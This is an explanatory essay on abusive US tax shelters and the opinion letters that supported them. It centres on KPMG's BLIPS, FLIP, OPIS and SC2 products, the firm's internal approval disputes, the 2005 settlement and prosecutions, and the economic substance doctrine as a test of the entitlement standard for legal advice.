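# Abusive Tax Shelter Opinions and the Entitlement Standard for Legal Advice

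## Tax shelters, opinion letters and what lawyers owe clients

An abusive tax shelter is a transaction whose main purpose is to obtain a tax benefit that the law, properly read, does not give. In the 1990s and early 2000s, accounting firms, law firms and banks in the United States sold such transactions to corporations and wealthy individuals. The buyer usually also received an opinion letter, in which a lawyer or accountant stated how likely the tax position was to survive a challenge. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, challenged many of these shelters, and the courts struck down a good number. The letters raised a problem for legal ethics because lawyers owe their clients loyal service within the law, and those who signed the letters could say they had provided it. One reply is the entitlement standard, which holds that an adviser may help clients obtain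 only what the law gives them, even if they could get away with more.

### How a paper loss cuts a tax bill

The US income tax rests on self-assessment. Taxpayers work out how the law applies to their affairs, calculate what they owe, and sign the return under penalty of perjury. The government audits few returns, so it never tests most taxpayers' reading of the law. Lavoie (2014), in *Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, a study of the tax bar, reports that the IRS audited 0.9 percent of returns in fiscal year 2011. Large companies face more scrutiny, but their audit rate had fallen by the 1990s. According to the Treasury Department's *The Problem of Corporate Tax Shelters* (1999), the IRS audited 77 percent of companies with assets above $100 million in 1980 and 35 percent in 1997. The rate fell partly because growth and inflation lifted more companies over the $100 million line.

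Taxpayers pay tax on their income after deductions, which are amounts the law lets them subtract. A loss on the sale of an asset can be deductible. The loss is the amount by which the sale price falls short of the asset's basis. Basis is the amount the law treats the taxpayer as having invested in the asset. Someone who buys shares for 100 and sells them for 80 has a basis of 100 and a capital loss of 20. If she also gained 50 on other shares that year, she can deduct the loss and pay tax on 30. The law limits how much capital loss an individual can deduct from salary, so these losses are worth most to people with large capital gains. In this example, the deduction reflects a real loss, since the shareholder is 20 poorer.

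Now suppose that a series of steps on paper raises her basis in the same shares to 1,000. She sells for 80 and reports a loss of 920, although she has still lost only 20. Much of the shelter business consisted of finding steps that would produce such inflated losses. The Treasury Department called these arrangements loss generators, because the surplus deduction or loss wipes out tax on unrelated income. Other shelters kept income out of the tax base altogether, pushed it into later years, or relabelled it as a kind of income taxed at a lower rate.

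### Evasion, avoidance and abusive shelters

Tax evasion is illegal and typically depends on concealment or falsehood. GAO's *Internal Revenue Service* (2003), Senate testimony from Congress's audit office, lists some cruder schemes of this sort: hiding income in trusts or offshore accounts, passing off personal expenses as business costs, or telling customers that the income tax is unconstitutional.

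Lawful avoidance ranges from selling a losing share in December rather than January to investing in low-income housing for the tax credit Congress attached to it. American judges have strongly defended it. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1934 that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes", a line tax advisers have quoted ever since. A year later, in *Gregory v. Helvering*, the Supreme Court upheld the decision of Hand's court and affirmed a taxpayer's right to reduce taxes by any means the law permits.

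Abusive shelters fall between the two. The client typically does form the companies, sign the contracts and move the money, but then claims a tax result that those steps should not produce. The tax scholar Michael Graetz, whom the Treasury Department quoted, defined such a shelter as "a deal done by very smart people that, absent tax considerations ..." GAO defined abusive shelters as very complicated transactions that promoters sell to corporations and wealthy individuals "to exploit tax loopholes and provide large, unintended tax benefits".

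GAO described a case that closely fits Graetz's words. In 1993 the supermarket company Winn-Dixie began buying life insurance on 36,000 of its employees, with itself as the only beneficiary. It then borrowed against the policies at interest rates averaging 11 percent and deducted the interest and fees. Over 60 years, the interest and fees would have exceeded everything the policies could return by several billion dollars. Without the deductions, no company would buy insurance on such terms. Winn-Dixie lost in the Tax Court and again on appeal.

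Few cases are as plain as that one. The Joint Committee on Taxation, whose tax specialists serve Congress, conceded in 2002 that no uniform standard distinguished shelters from ordinary tax planning. The IRS dealt with this partly by publishing a list of transactions it regarded as tax avoidance, which covered 27 kinds by August 2003. Listing a transaction did not settle whether it was legal. Taxpayers could still defend it in court, and some did. The line between shelters and evasion is not always clear either, because a complicated shelter may also rest on false statements about what the parties did or intended.

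### The opinion letter

*U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes an opinion letter as written advice on whether the law permits a transaction and how likely the transaction is to survive in court if the IRS challenges it. A properly made letter typically sets out the facts and any assumptions, explains the relevant law, applies the law to the facts, and ends with a conclusion at a stated confidence level, such as "more likely than not". Traditionally the writer was an independent tax expert who had no financial stake in the deal and who wrote for one client about that client's affairs.

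Most opinion letters have nothing to do with tax shelters. Rose, in *The Tax Lawyer's Dilemma*, points out that companies need them for mergers, securities offerings and audits of their accounts, and that the law is uncertain enough for an honest taxpayer to want one. People other than the client may also rely on them, such as the other side in a business deal. Unlike an ordinary adviser, a shelter's promoter, meaning the person or firm that designed it and sold it to many clients, used a letter from a well-known firm to reassure hesitant buyers.

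An opinion letter also shielded clients from penalties. Under the rules of the 1990s, a taxpayer who substantially underpaid owed the missing tax, interest, and commonly a penalty of 20 percent of the underpayment. The taxpayer could usually escape the penalty by showing that he had relied in good faith on a professional's opinion. Clients paid for the letter before filing because this defence depends on what the taxpayer believed when he filed, and a letter bought after an audit had begun would do him little good.

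A hypothetical shelter that removes $10 million of tax shows roughly what the letter's protection was worth. If the IRS finds the shelter and wins, the client pays the $10 million with interest, plus a $2 million penalty if he has no letter. If the chance of that outcome is 35 percent, the letter saves him $700,000 on average. That percentage was the audit rate for large companies in 1997, so using it assumes that every audit uncovers and defeats the shelter. According to Rose, fees for shelter opinions ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some lawyers charged $1 million or more. Those fees were roughly in line with the letter's value to a client who cared only about the penalty and not about the legal analysis. Tax lawyers call relying on the other 65 percent, the chance of no audit, "playing the audit lottery."

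A client with an opinion letter could still owe interest and lose the cost of the shelter, so Rose goes too far in saying that such a client ran virtually no risk. In one case that the Treasury Department cited, transaction costs came to about $24.8 million against hoped-for tax savings of $93.5 million. As for penalties, the New York State Bar Association told Congress in 1999 that a favourable opinion did not technically excuse a taxpayer by itself, but that it made them much harder for the IRS to impose. Many buyers missed the distinction and treated the letter as an insurance policy.

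### The market and what it cost

The first mass market for tax shelters developed in the 1970s. Financial advisers sold middle-income professionals shares in ventures the buyers often knew nothing about, such as jojoba farms, cattle feeding, wind power and films. Many of these ventures borrowed heavily on loans that the investors had no personal duty to repay. The borrowing gave investors deductions far larger than the cash they had put in, and they set the resulting losses against their salaries. Lawyers also supplied opinions for these shelters. Lavoie describes many of the opinions as evasive about the law, mistaken about the facts, or silent on the chance of success.

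Congress largely ended this trade in 1986 with the passive loss rules, which generally stop individuals from deducting business losses from their salary unless they materially participate in running the business. The government had tightened its rules for opinion writers two years earlier, but Lavoie mainly credits the change in tax law. This episode gives reason to doubt that better professional ethics alone will stop shelters.

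The same reform helped bring about the next wave of shelters. According to the Treasury Department, it left shelter specialists looking for work and removed many of the tax breaks corporations had relied on, which made new ways of sheltering income more valuable to them. Companies had also begun to treat their tax departments as profit centres. A company with $1,000 of income and a 35 percent tax rate pays $350 in tax. If a shelter cuts its taxable income by $200 without changing the profit it reports to shareholders, the company pays $280, and investors see a tax rate of 28 percent. Companies then felt pressure to match their rivals' lower rates.

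The tax shelters of the 1990s were harder to stop than the jojoba farms because they had no weakness in common. Each exploited a different gap or mismatch in the tax code, often using complex financial instruments and a foreign or tax-exempt party paid to absorb the taxable side of the deal. Promoters made clients sign confidentiality agreements to keep competitors from copying the idea and the government from learning of it. Some promoters charged a share of the tax saved.

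Firms also worked from templates. A firm would design a shelter once and then fit it to each buyer's circumstances, so a mass-produced shelter looked like custom work. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff considered this the decisive change. They drew a sharp distinction between an adviser who answers a client's question about a real business deal and a firm that invents a tax product and goes looking for buyers. Their inquiry centred on the accounting firm KPMG, but Ernst & Young, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Deutsche Bank and J.P. Morgan Chase also sold their own shelters. Shelters could spread very fast. One used property trusts that banks set up only to liquidate them a year or two later. The mortgages in closely held trusts of the relevant kind grew from $9 billion in 1995 to $111 billion in 1997, and Congress closed the loophole in 1998.

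The amount of revenue the government lost is uncertain because shelters are designed to hide income. In 1999 the Treasury Department could cite only an estimate of $10 billion a year from *Forbes* magazine and others, which it called unscientific. In the best-known official estimate, from 2003, an IRS contractor put the average annual loss for 1993 to 1999 at between $11.6 billion and $15.1 billion. The yearly estimates rose throughout the period, from $9.0–12.1 billion in 1993 to $14.5–18.4 billion in 1999. GAO noted that corporations paid almost $2 trillion in income tax from 1993 to 2002, or about $200 billion a year. The contractor's average range is roughly 6 to 8 percent of that annual figure.

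GAO, the Treasury, the IRS and the contractor all doubted these numbers. The estimates relied on surveys in which IRS managers applied their own ideas of what counted as abusive, which could push the total either way. They also covered only the very largest corporations, leaving out partnerships, smaller companies and the wealthy individuals who bought many of the shelters, so the true loss may well have been higher. Separately, an IRS database showed $33 billion in potential losses from listed transactions and $52 billion from others with some suspicious features. Those totals span many years and make no allowance for cases that the taxpayer might win or settle. A month after the testimony, the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Urges Crackdown on Tax Shelter Abuse* reported Senator Norm Coleman's figure of $11 billion to $15 billion a year without mentioning these doubts. The evidence supports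 no more than GAO's own summary, "tens of billions of dollars over about a decade".

### Loyal service and its limits

Lord Brougham, defending Queen Caroline before the House of Lords in 1820, said that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world, and that person is his client". Writers on legal ethics call a more moderate version of this idea the standard conception of the lawyer's role. It holds that a lawyer must put the client's interests ahead of other people's and serve the client's aims whether or not she approves of them. It also holds that a lawyer who gives lawful service deserves no moral blame for what the client does with it.

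Many tax lawyers have seen their work this way. Lavoie quotes one practitioner who promised to make sure that his clients did not pay "one dime more tax than is absolutely required". Lavoie objects that Brougham was speaking in a trial, with an opponent to answer him and judges to decide. A lawyer who plans a transaction has neither, and if no one audits the return, no one else will check her view of the law.

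Even so, the standard conception protects only lawful service, so a lawyer who helps a client hide income cannot appeal to it. It is harder to tell whether a shelter is lawful, as a simplified version of one from the 1990s shows. Under the tax code at the time, a company that received an asset "subject to" a debt could sometimes count the debt towards its basis in the asset. Suppose a foreign company owes 1,000 and has pledged ten assets, worth 100 each, as security for the whole debt. It transfers one asset to an American affiliate. Nobody expects the affiliate to repay the loan, but the asset is literally subject to a debt of 1,000, so the affiliate claims a basis of 1,000, sells the asset for 100, and reports a loss of 900. The matching gain belongs to the foreign company, which pays no US tax on it.

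No one in this example has actually lost 900. Until Congress changed the provision in June 1999, however, lawyers had to advise on the words as they stood. In *Gregory*, the Supreme Court affirmed the right to reduce one's taxes, then said the question was whether the taxpayer had done "the thing which the statute intended". A lawyer who takes both parts of that passage seriously must look beyond the wording, but she may not rewrite the statute. If loyal service ends at the limits of the law, she has to decide where those limits lie when the words of a statute seem to allow an absurd result.

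## What KPMG sold and how its opinions were produced

In 1999, tax lawyers and accountants at KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms in the world, had to decide whether to sign opinions on a tax shelter called BLIPS (Bond Linked Issue Premium Structure). They argued about it by email for more than a year. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later obtained the emails, along with sales scripts, fee breakdowns and bank memos, so outsiders can follow in unusual detail how the firm came to sign its opinions.

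KPMG decided in the late 1990s to develop tax products it could sell to many clients, partly because rival firms were already making money this way. The Senate staff studied four of KPMG's products.

| Shelter | Years sold | Buyers | KPMG's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 1996–1999 | 80 people | $17 million |
| OPIS | 1998–1999 | 111 people | $28 million |
| BLIPS | 1999–2000 | 186 people | $53 million |
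| SC2 | 2000–2001 | 58 companies | $26 million |

KPMG supplied these figures, which may be low. Other information the subcommittee received indicated that BLIPS fees were closer to $80 million and OPIS fees were above $50 million. The government had far more at stake. By June 2002, the IRS had identified 186 BLIPS users who had claimed a total of $4.4 billion in losses, an average of nearly $24 million each.

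### How BLIPS turned a loan into a tax loss

The Senate staff worked through the example of a client with $20 million of income to shelter. He first set up a company he alone owned and put in $1.4 million in cash, 7 percent of the loss he wanted. The company then borrowed $50 million from a bank for seven years at 16 percent interest, about twice the market rate. In return for the high rate, the bank paid the company another $20 million upfront, called the loan premium.

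The premium was the present value of the extra interest. Annual interest on a $50 million loan is $4 million at a market rate of 8 percent and $8 million at 16 percent. An extra $4 million a year for seven years is worth roughly $20 million at the outset. Economically, the company had borrowed $70 million at 8 percent, although the loan was written as $50 million at 16 percent.

Next, the company formed a partnership with two affiliates of Presidio, an investment firm run by two former KPMG tax professionals. The company contributed its entire $71.4 million, and the partnership took over the loan. Presidio's affiliates added about $155,000, a tenth of the partnership's money after subtracting the full $70 million owed to the bank. A swap agreement with the bank brought the interest rate down to the market level. The partnership then converted most of its money into euros, under a contract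 to convert it back within 30 to 60 days, and placed small bets against low-risk foreign currencies.

After 60 to 180 days, the client's company left the partnership. The partnership repaid the $50 million, plus a "prepayment penalty" equal to the unused part of the premium, so the bank recovered the whole $70 million. The client's company took its share of what remained, in cash or securities.

The tax loss came from how the opinion writers counted the debt. A partner's basis in a partnership rises by the money he contributes and falls by any debt of his that the partnership takes over. If the client's debt was $70 million, his basis was $1.4 million, the amount he had actually invested. The opinion writers subtracted only the $50 million principal and arrived at a basis of $21.4 million. When the client sold what he had received from the partnership, he could report a loss of about $20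 million, although his actual loss was at most $1.4 million.

A Presidio employee broke down the 7 percent for a typical deal in an email to KPMG in May 2000. For a $20 million loss, her percentages give these amounts:

| Item | Share of the claimed loss | On a $20 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Management fees | 2.75% | $550,000 |
| Bank fees | 1.25% | $250,000 |
| KPMG's fee | 1.25% | $250,000 |
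| Trading loss | 0.70% | $140,000 |
| Guaranteed payment and net interest | 0.14% | $28,000 |
| Net return to "Class A", apparently the client | 0.91% | $182,000 |
| Total | 7.00% | $1,400,000 |

The typical deal thus included a trading loss, even though the opinion letters relied on the client's expectation of a profit. The breakdown does not list Brown & Wood separately. This New York law firm, which later became part of Sidley Austin Brown & Wood, supplied a second opinion for $50,000 per letter, and apparently received more when the client wanted a larger loss.

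The client took little market risk. The bank required collateral of 101 percent of the loan and premium, or $70.8 million, which left only about $800,000 of the partnership's money free. The bank also had to approve trades in advance and could end the loan if the collateral fell short. The client's main risk was that the IRS would disallow the deduction. Jeffrey Eischeid, who led the BLIPS effort at KPMG, put the tax benefit at 20 to 45 percent of the loss, which in this example is $4 million to $9 million for an outlay of $1.4 million. At the low end, ignoring interest, the client came out ahead on average if he had a better than 35 percent chance of keeping the deduction. A 20 percent penalty for losing the deduction would raise the break-even chance to about 46 percent. A letter that removed the penalty therefore made BLIPS worth buying at a lower chance of success.

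The banks understood that they were financing tax shelters. An employee of HVB, a German bank that earned about $5.45 million from BLIPS in under three months, wrote in his notes that the investor paid the 7 percent "for tax sheltering". Eischeid asked Deutsche Bank three times to state that a loan with such a large premium met industry standards, and the bank refused each time but still made the loans. The executive who approved them asked staff to keep a low profile and limit the product to 25 customers.

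### FLIP, OPIS and SC2

KPMG designed BLIPS to replace OPIS, which had replaced FLIP. The two earlier shelters exploited a rule about companies that buy back their own shares. The law usually treats a buyback as a sale, so the shareholder subtracts his basis from the payment. If he still has the same stake in the company afterwards, the law treats the payment as a dividend, and he cannot subtract his basis. For this test, his stake includes shares that his relatives and related companies own or have an option to buy. This can be unfair to a husband who sells back all his shares in a company his wife owns, because he pays tax on a dividend and has no shares left to carry his basis. Treasury regulations therefore move his basis to his wife's shares.

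The tax scholar Calvin Johnson, in *Tales from the KPMG Skunk Works*, described how the shelters used this rule to produce a $100 million loss. A Cayman Islands shell company borrowed $100 million from the Swiss bank UBS, bought UBS shares with it, sold them back to UBS about two months later and repaid the loan, so the money never left the bank. The client bought an option on 85 percent of the shell, which made him and the shell related for tax purposes. He also bought a few UBS shares and an option on as many as the shell had sold back. KPMG's position was that the shell had kept its stake in UBS through the client, so the buyback was a dividend and the shell's unused basis of $100 million moved to the client's few shares. He sold those shares and reported the loss. The fees came to $7 million, and the loss saved him $20 million in tax at the 20 percent capital gains rate of the time.

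Johnson argues that the buyback was a sale. When a company cancels shares, each remaining share represents a larger part of the business. A shareholder who owns 60 percent of what is left has regained 60 percent of what he gave up, so his buyback looks much like a dividend. The shell, even counting the client's options, held about 0.2 percent of UBS and so regained almost nothing. As a seller, it could use its own basis, which left none to shift. Johnson also points out that the regulation allows only a "proper" adjustment. The adjustment is meant to prevent double taxation, and here nobody had lost the $100 million. Courts could also reject the loss on more general grounds, because the client had no realistic prospect of profit before tax. UBS shares would have had to rise at an annual rate of about 150 percent to cover the fees in two months.

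The argument about the sale is disputable because the options restored the shell's percentage stake on paper, and the Supreme Court had made changes in percentage ownership central to the test. The point about proper adjustments is stronger because it holds even if KPMG was right about the dividend. In its presentation notes, KPMG called OPIS a clever use of the buyback rules "in a context that was not intended".

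When Johnson wrote in July 2005, he had agreed to serve as an expert witness for buyers suing KPMG. No court had yet ruled on FLIP or OPIS, and he relied heavily on settlements. The IRS had offered buyers of these shelters a settlement in which they gave up 80 percent of the loss and still faced penalties, and 92 percent of the 488 buyers it had identified accepted. Johnson overstates this evidence when he treats it as the independent judgments of 450 tax lawyers, because clients also settle to avoid expense and publicity, and a single appeal on the common legal question might have decided most of the cases. But he also calculates that a lawyer who gave the shelter a 25 percent chance in court should have refused the offer, so few of the lawyers can have shared KPMG's view that the shelter would probably win.

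KPMG sold SC2 to owners of profitable companies whose income is taxed to the shareholders. The owner donated 90 percent of the shares to a tax-exempt body, such as a police pension fund, but in effect only lent them for two or three years. During that time, 90 percent of the income escaped tax, while nearly all the cash stayed in the company for the owner to collect later.

### How KPMG approved BLIPS

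KPMG had a formal procedure for new products. Its Tax Innovation Center collected ideas from the staff and in 2001 set a target of 150 new ideas for its "idea bank". Washington National Tax, the firm's group of technical experts, then checked whether each product complied with the law. The Department of Professional Practice, under Larry DeLap, did the final review and also considered the risk to the firm's reputation. The firm's policy was to sell only products with a better than 50 percent chance of surviving an IRS challenge. This was stricter than the accounting profession's standard of roughly one chance in three.

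Presidio brought the idea for BLIPS to KPMG, which took it up in late 1998. In February 1999, colleagues told John Lanning, the head of the tax practice, that they expected to finish the technical review in about a month. He replied that this was "far too long". On 19 February nearly a dozen experts met and identified six major legal issues. Mark Watson, the expert responsible for this type of product, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that most of them left thinking BLIPS was dead. Two senior partners took on some of the hardest questions, including whether the transaction had any economic substance, and reported two weeks later that they had resolved them. By late April Watson was satisfied with his own part of the review.

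Watson changed his mind after meetings on 30 April and 1 May, where Presidio explained to KPMG staff how the investments would work. According to Watson, a Presidio representative said that the chance of a profit was remote and that the bank could veto how the partnership invested the money. Watson wrote to DeLap that he now doubted whether clients could reasonably claim to expect a profit, and whether the bank was making a real loan. DeLap told the firm's leaders that KPMG should not approve a product over the objection of its chief expert on the subject. Lanning answered that he was amazed, and complained that the delay was the opposite of "speed to market".

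On 10 May Philip Wiesner, who ran Washington National Tax, tried to end the argument. He reminded his colleagues that their opinion was only as good as the facts it relied on. He then raised two business questions: whether they had drafted the opinion with enough limiting language, and whether they were "being paid enough to offset the risks of potential litigation". He thought KPMG should charge a lot, since the IRS would clearly regard BLIPS as a tax shelter. Jeffrey Stein, the second most senior person in the tax practice, replied with a crude joke and voted to go ahead.

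Wiesner, Watson and two colleagues, including Steven Rosenthal, met that afternoon. They kept the favourable opinion and agreed that the client, the bank and Presidio would sign additional statements of fact to support it. Rosenthal dissented on whether the client was truly the borrower. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree with him, but he could not conclude that the position was more likely than not to succeed. Watson gave in the next day. He wrote, "I don't like this product and would prefer not to be associated with it," but said he could reluctantly live with the opinion if the parties made the statements.

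DeLap did not think this was enough and told Lanning so in person. Lanning told him to speak to Watson again. DeLap says he then telephoned Watson, who gave a much clearer endorsement. Watson told the Senate staff that he remembered no such call and never clearly supported BLIPS after the May meetings. DeLap approved the product on 19 May.

Both sides included qualified experts, and Wiesner and another senior partner, Richard Smith, affirmed the opinion. But the emails show that Wiesner had based his overall opinion on the specialists' approval of their separate parts, and that Watson left the question of economic substance to Wiesner and Smith. When the Senate staff asked DeLap whether he had personally concluded that BLIPS met the requirements of the law, he declined to say that he had. He had approved it because Washington National Tax had completed its review. Wiesner, Watson and DeLap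 could each cite someone else's judgment, and a client who read the finished letter would not have known this.

The doubts continued after approval. A training presentation from June rated BLIPS at about 10 on a risk scale of 1 to 10. In July Watson calculated that the currency trades would have to earn 240 percent a year to break even. Smith and Wiesner confirmed that they were still comfortable with the economics. In March 2000, with sales well under way, Rosenthal wrote that KPMG could not reasonably issue a favourable opinion on economic substance.

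### How KPMG and Brown & Wood wrote the letters

KPMG wrote a prototype letter for each product and based every client's letter on it. The legal analysis depended on factual statements, or representations, by the people involved. In the BLIPS letter, the client represented that he had independently reviewed the economics of the investment and believed it offered "a reasonable opportunity to earn a reasonable pre-tax profit". This mattered because the deduction required economic substance, and an expectation of profit was the main evidence of it.

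KPMG drafted its clients' representations without consulting them and then asked them to sign, though it negotiated the wording of the banks' representations with the banks. Joseph Jacoboni, a FLIP buyer who later sued the firm, said in his complaint that he refused to sign at first because he did not understand the transaction and could not verify the facts. By his account, KPMG would not change a word, and he signed after nearly two months as his tax return deadline approached. This is one litigant's account, but the clients' statements did match from one letter to the next. Treasury regulations already barred basing an opinion on a statement that the taxpayer had reason to know was unlikely to be true.

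DeLap had seen the problem in April 1999, when an early draft also stated that the parties intended to complete all three stages of the seven-year investment. He warned that nobody would believe this if 50 investors all left after the first stage. KPMG dropped that statement and kept the one about profit. In February 2000 Wiesner noted that all of the 66 or so deals from 1999 had closed by the end of that year and produced their tax losses. He recommended that KPMG deliver the letters for those deals and then stop selling BLIPS, but the firm kept selling to people it had already approached.

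A second opinion is valuable when its author has examined the question independently. KPMG and Brown & Wood exchanged drafts of their BLIPS opinions, relied on the same representations and produced letters with many nearly identical paragraphs. The law firm often issued its letter without speaking to the client. It also depended on KPMG for a steady flow of business. For FLIP, KPMG agreed to pay Brown & Wood a fee whenever a salesperson used the law firm's name, even if the buyer never asked for its letter. In court filings, the IRS alleged that Brown & Wood had issued about 600 opinions on shelters from KPMG and other promoters, mainly through one partner, Raymond Ruble.

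### Sales targets and fees

KPMG expected its tax professionals to sell. Managers set revenue goals, tracked sales efforts in a database and urged partners with low totals to catch up. In early 2000 Wiesner asked partners in Washington National Tax, the group that judged whether products were lawful, to postpone work that earned no revenue and focus for five months on meeting their own revenue target.

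KPMG marketed SC2 the most aggressively. Staff at a KPMG call centre in Indiana telephoned thousands of companies, and the firm searched confidential data from clients' tax returns for likely buyers. One sales guide suggested telling a hesitant client that KPMG had capped the number of sales and that places were running out, whether or not this was true. If a client's own lawyer objected, the guide suggested persuading the client not to use that lawyer for the deal. It also listed a second opinion from a law firm and, as a last resort, insurance against losing the tax benefit.

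Most of the fees grew with the size of the tax loss. DeLap believed the profession's rules prohibited this, because a fee that depends on the result gives an adviser a reason to favour that result. His colleagues objected that his reading would cost the firm millions of dollars. More than 20 states barred accountants from charging contingent fees. For OPIS, managers told staff to have clients sign in a state that allowed these fees and to do most of the work there.

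### The decision not to register

Federal law required promoters to register tax shelters with the IRS. In May 1998 a KPMG partner, Gregg Ritchie, wrote to Stein recommending that the firm not register OPIS, even assuming it met the legal definition of a shelter. He wrote that an average sale would earn KPMG $360,000 and that the penalty would be at most $31,000. He added that no competitor registered such products, that the IRS was doing little to enforce the rule and that official guidance was unclear. He thought KPMG would be unable to compete if it were the only firm to register.

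Only the memo's point about unclear guidance concerned what the law required. The rest treated a legal duty as a small cost. DeLap advised the firm to register OPIS and later gave the same advice about BLIPS, but the head of the tax practice overruled him both times. As of 2003, KPMG had not registered any of its products. Ritchie's estimate of the cost was also far too low. His figures imply penalties of about $2.4 million for all 79 OPIS transactions, but in 2005 KPMG paid $100 million in civil fines for failing to register OPIS and three other shelters.

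### KPMG's defence

KPMG denied to the Senate that it promoted tax shelters. In a court filing against the IRS, it said it did not organise shelters but advised clients one-on-one about their own tax situations. It called its products "tax solutions" or "tax strategies", and said they all came from legitimate tax planning and none had to be registered. It also said it could not reliably add up revenue by product because it fitted each strategy to the client's circumstances. A senior tax professional told the investigators that KPMG had deliberately set a higher standard for its opinions than the profession required. The firm also said it had stopped marketing aggressive products meant for many clients.

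Parts of this defence had some merit in 2003. Selling a generic shelter was not illegal in itself, and no court had yet ruled on BLIPS. The claim about one-on-one advice is much harder to accept. KPMG's own manual defined a tax solution as an idea that could suit more than one client and that the firm expected to sell repeatedly. KPMG representatives first told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that telemarketing was against firm policy. After being shown the documents on SC2, another KPMG professional admitted that the calls to thousands of companies had taken place.

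In February 2005 the subcommittee issued a second, bipartisan report with the support of its Republican chairman, Norm Coleman. Its central finding on KPMG, which Johnson quotes, repeats the earlier report's almost word for word. By June 2005, while negotiating to avoid indictment, KPMG itself was calling what had happened "unlawful conduct".

### The settlement and the prosecutions

KPMG and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 29 August 2005. According to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), the firm admitted to a fraud that generated at least $11 billion in false tax losses. According to court papers, the lost tax was at least $2.5 billion. The case covered FLIP, OPIS, BLIPS and a related shelter called SOS, but not SC2. The $456 million consisted of $100 million for failing to register the shelters, $128 million for the fees KPMG had earned,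 and $228 million in restitution for taxes that the government could no longer collect because KPMG had held back documents until the legal deadline passed.

Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charge if KPMG met their conditions until the end of 2006, and a court dismissed the charge in January 2007. The firm had to close its tax practice for wealthy individuals, give up pre-packaged tax products and accept an outside monitor for three years.

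KPMG also admitted that its opinion letters for the four shelters were false in many respects. The letters described the transactions as legitimate investments, though the clients entered them to obtain a tax loss. The BLIPS letters also misstated how long the transaction would last and why the client ended it. An opinion that rests on invented facts is wrong under almost any view of an adviser's duties, so BLIPS is a weaker test of the entitlement standard than an honest letter about a real loophole would be.

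The first nine defendants were Stein, Lanning, Smith, Eischeid, Wiesner, Ruble, Presidio's two founders, John Larson and Robert Pfaff, and Watson, who had objected to BLIPS but then agreed to accept it. Prosecutors later charged more people. In July 2007 Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed the charges against 13 former KPMG partners and employees, including Stein, Lanning, Smith, Eischeid, Wiesner and Watson. He found that prosecutors had pressed KPMG to stop paying its former staff's legal fees, which it would normally have paid. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Stein* in August 2008, holding that the government had violated the defendants' right to counsel. Neither court decided whether the 13 had committed fraud.

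The case went ahead against the few remaining defendants. In December 2008 a New York jury convicted Larson, Pfaff and Ruble of tax evasion and acquitted David Greenberg, a former KPMG partner. Of the three convicted, only Ruble had signed opinions as a lawyer in private practice.

Jenkens & Gilchrist, a large law firm based in Dallas, closed in March 2007 because of its shelter business. Paul Daugerdas, a tax lawyer in its Chicago office, had built a lucrative practice designing shelters and writing the opinions that supported them. When it closed, the firm accepted a $76 million IRS penalty and reached an agreement with prosecutors that spared it criminal charges. A jury convicted Daugerdas in 2011, but the judge ordered a new trial because a juror had lied about her background. A second jury convicted him in 2013, and the court sentenced him to 15 years in prison the following year.

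## When a loophole gives a taxpayer an entitlement

A defender of the tax bar could condemn KPMG and still reject the entitlement standard. On this view, the KPMG opinions were fraud under any theory of legal ethics because they rested on false facts, so they give no reason to think that a lawyer must also refuse to write an honest letter about a transaction that fits the words of the tax code.

The objection is right about BLIPS, but FLIP and OPIS also depended on a disputed point of law. Even without the false statements in their opinion letters, a lawyer would still have to decide whether a Cayman Islands company's unused basis can move to an American client's shares. In an email that Johnson quotes, an employee of UBS, the bank that financed some of these deals, wrote that "the losses are not real but only tax relevant." A lawyer could have put that sentence in the opinion letter and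 still argued that the tax code allowed the loss.

Cases differ in what is wrong with the taxpayer's claim. Some taxpayers claim a benefit based on false facts, such as a loan that nobody intended as a loan. The facts that the law requires for the benefit do not exist, so these taxpayers have no entitlement to it, whatever method one uses to interpret statutes.

Other taxpayers carry out a real transaction that has no purpose apart from tax. In 1953 Karl Knetsch bought $4 million of savings bonds from an insurance company, using $4,000 of his own money and a loan from the same company for the rest. The bonds earned 2.5 percent and the loan cost 3.5 percent. He paid $140,000 of interest in advance, borrowed $99,000 back against the bonds within days, and claimed a deduction for the interest. This left him about $41,000 out of pocket, which was less than the deduction was worth to a man in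 a high tax bracket. Although he hid nothing and made nothing up, the Supreme Court refused the deduction in 1960 because he stood to gain nothing of substance from the deal except the tax saving.

In the remaining cases, a gap in the text gives a taxpayer with an ordinary business or a genuine loss a benefit that Congress did not plan. *Gitlitz v. Commissioner* (2001) concerned an insolvent company whose lenders had forgiven about $2 million of debt. Forgiven debt normally counts as income, but the code excused insolvent companies from paying tax on it. Another provision still let the two shareholders add the forgiven amount to the basis of their shares. The higher basis let them deduct business losses they had been unable to use, even though the lenders had in effect paid for those losses. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that the text allowed this. Congress changed the provision the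 next year.

The hard question for the entitlement standard is how far the treatment of Knetsch should extend towards the shareholders in *Gitlitz*. American courts have approached it through the economic substance doctrine.

### From Gregory v. Helvering to section 7701(o)

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in a second company. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, in 1928 she created a new corporation, had her company transfer the shares to it, dissolved it six days after its creation, and received the shares. She then sold them and claimed the lower tax on capital gains, relying on a provision that let businesses reorganise without paying tax. The steps followed the provision's terms, but in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court held that creating a corporation only to pass on shares was not the kind of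 reorganisation the statute covered.

*Patel v. Commissioner*, a November 2025 U.S. Tax Court decision published in the *United States Tax Court Reports*, traces how the doctrine developed from there. Judges came to ask an objective question, whether the transaction had economic effects beyond its tax benefits, and a subjective one, whether the taxpayer had a business purpose other than tax. They disagreed about how to combine the two tests. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, required a transaction to pass both. Some other courts accepted either, and a third group weighed a range of factors. The same deal could therefore be treated differently in different parts of the country.

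Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o). The section sets out a two-part test:

- the transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax; and
- the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it, again apart from federal income tax.

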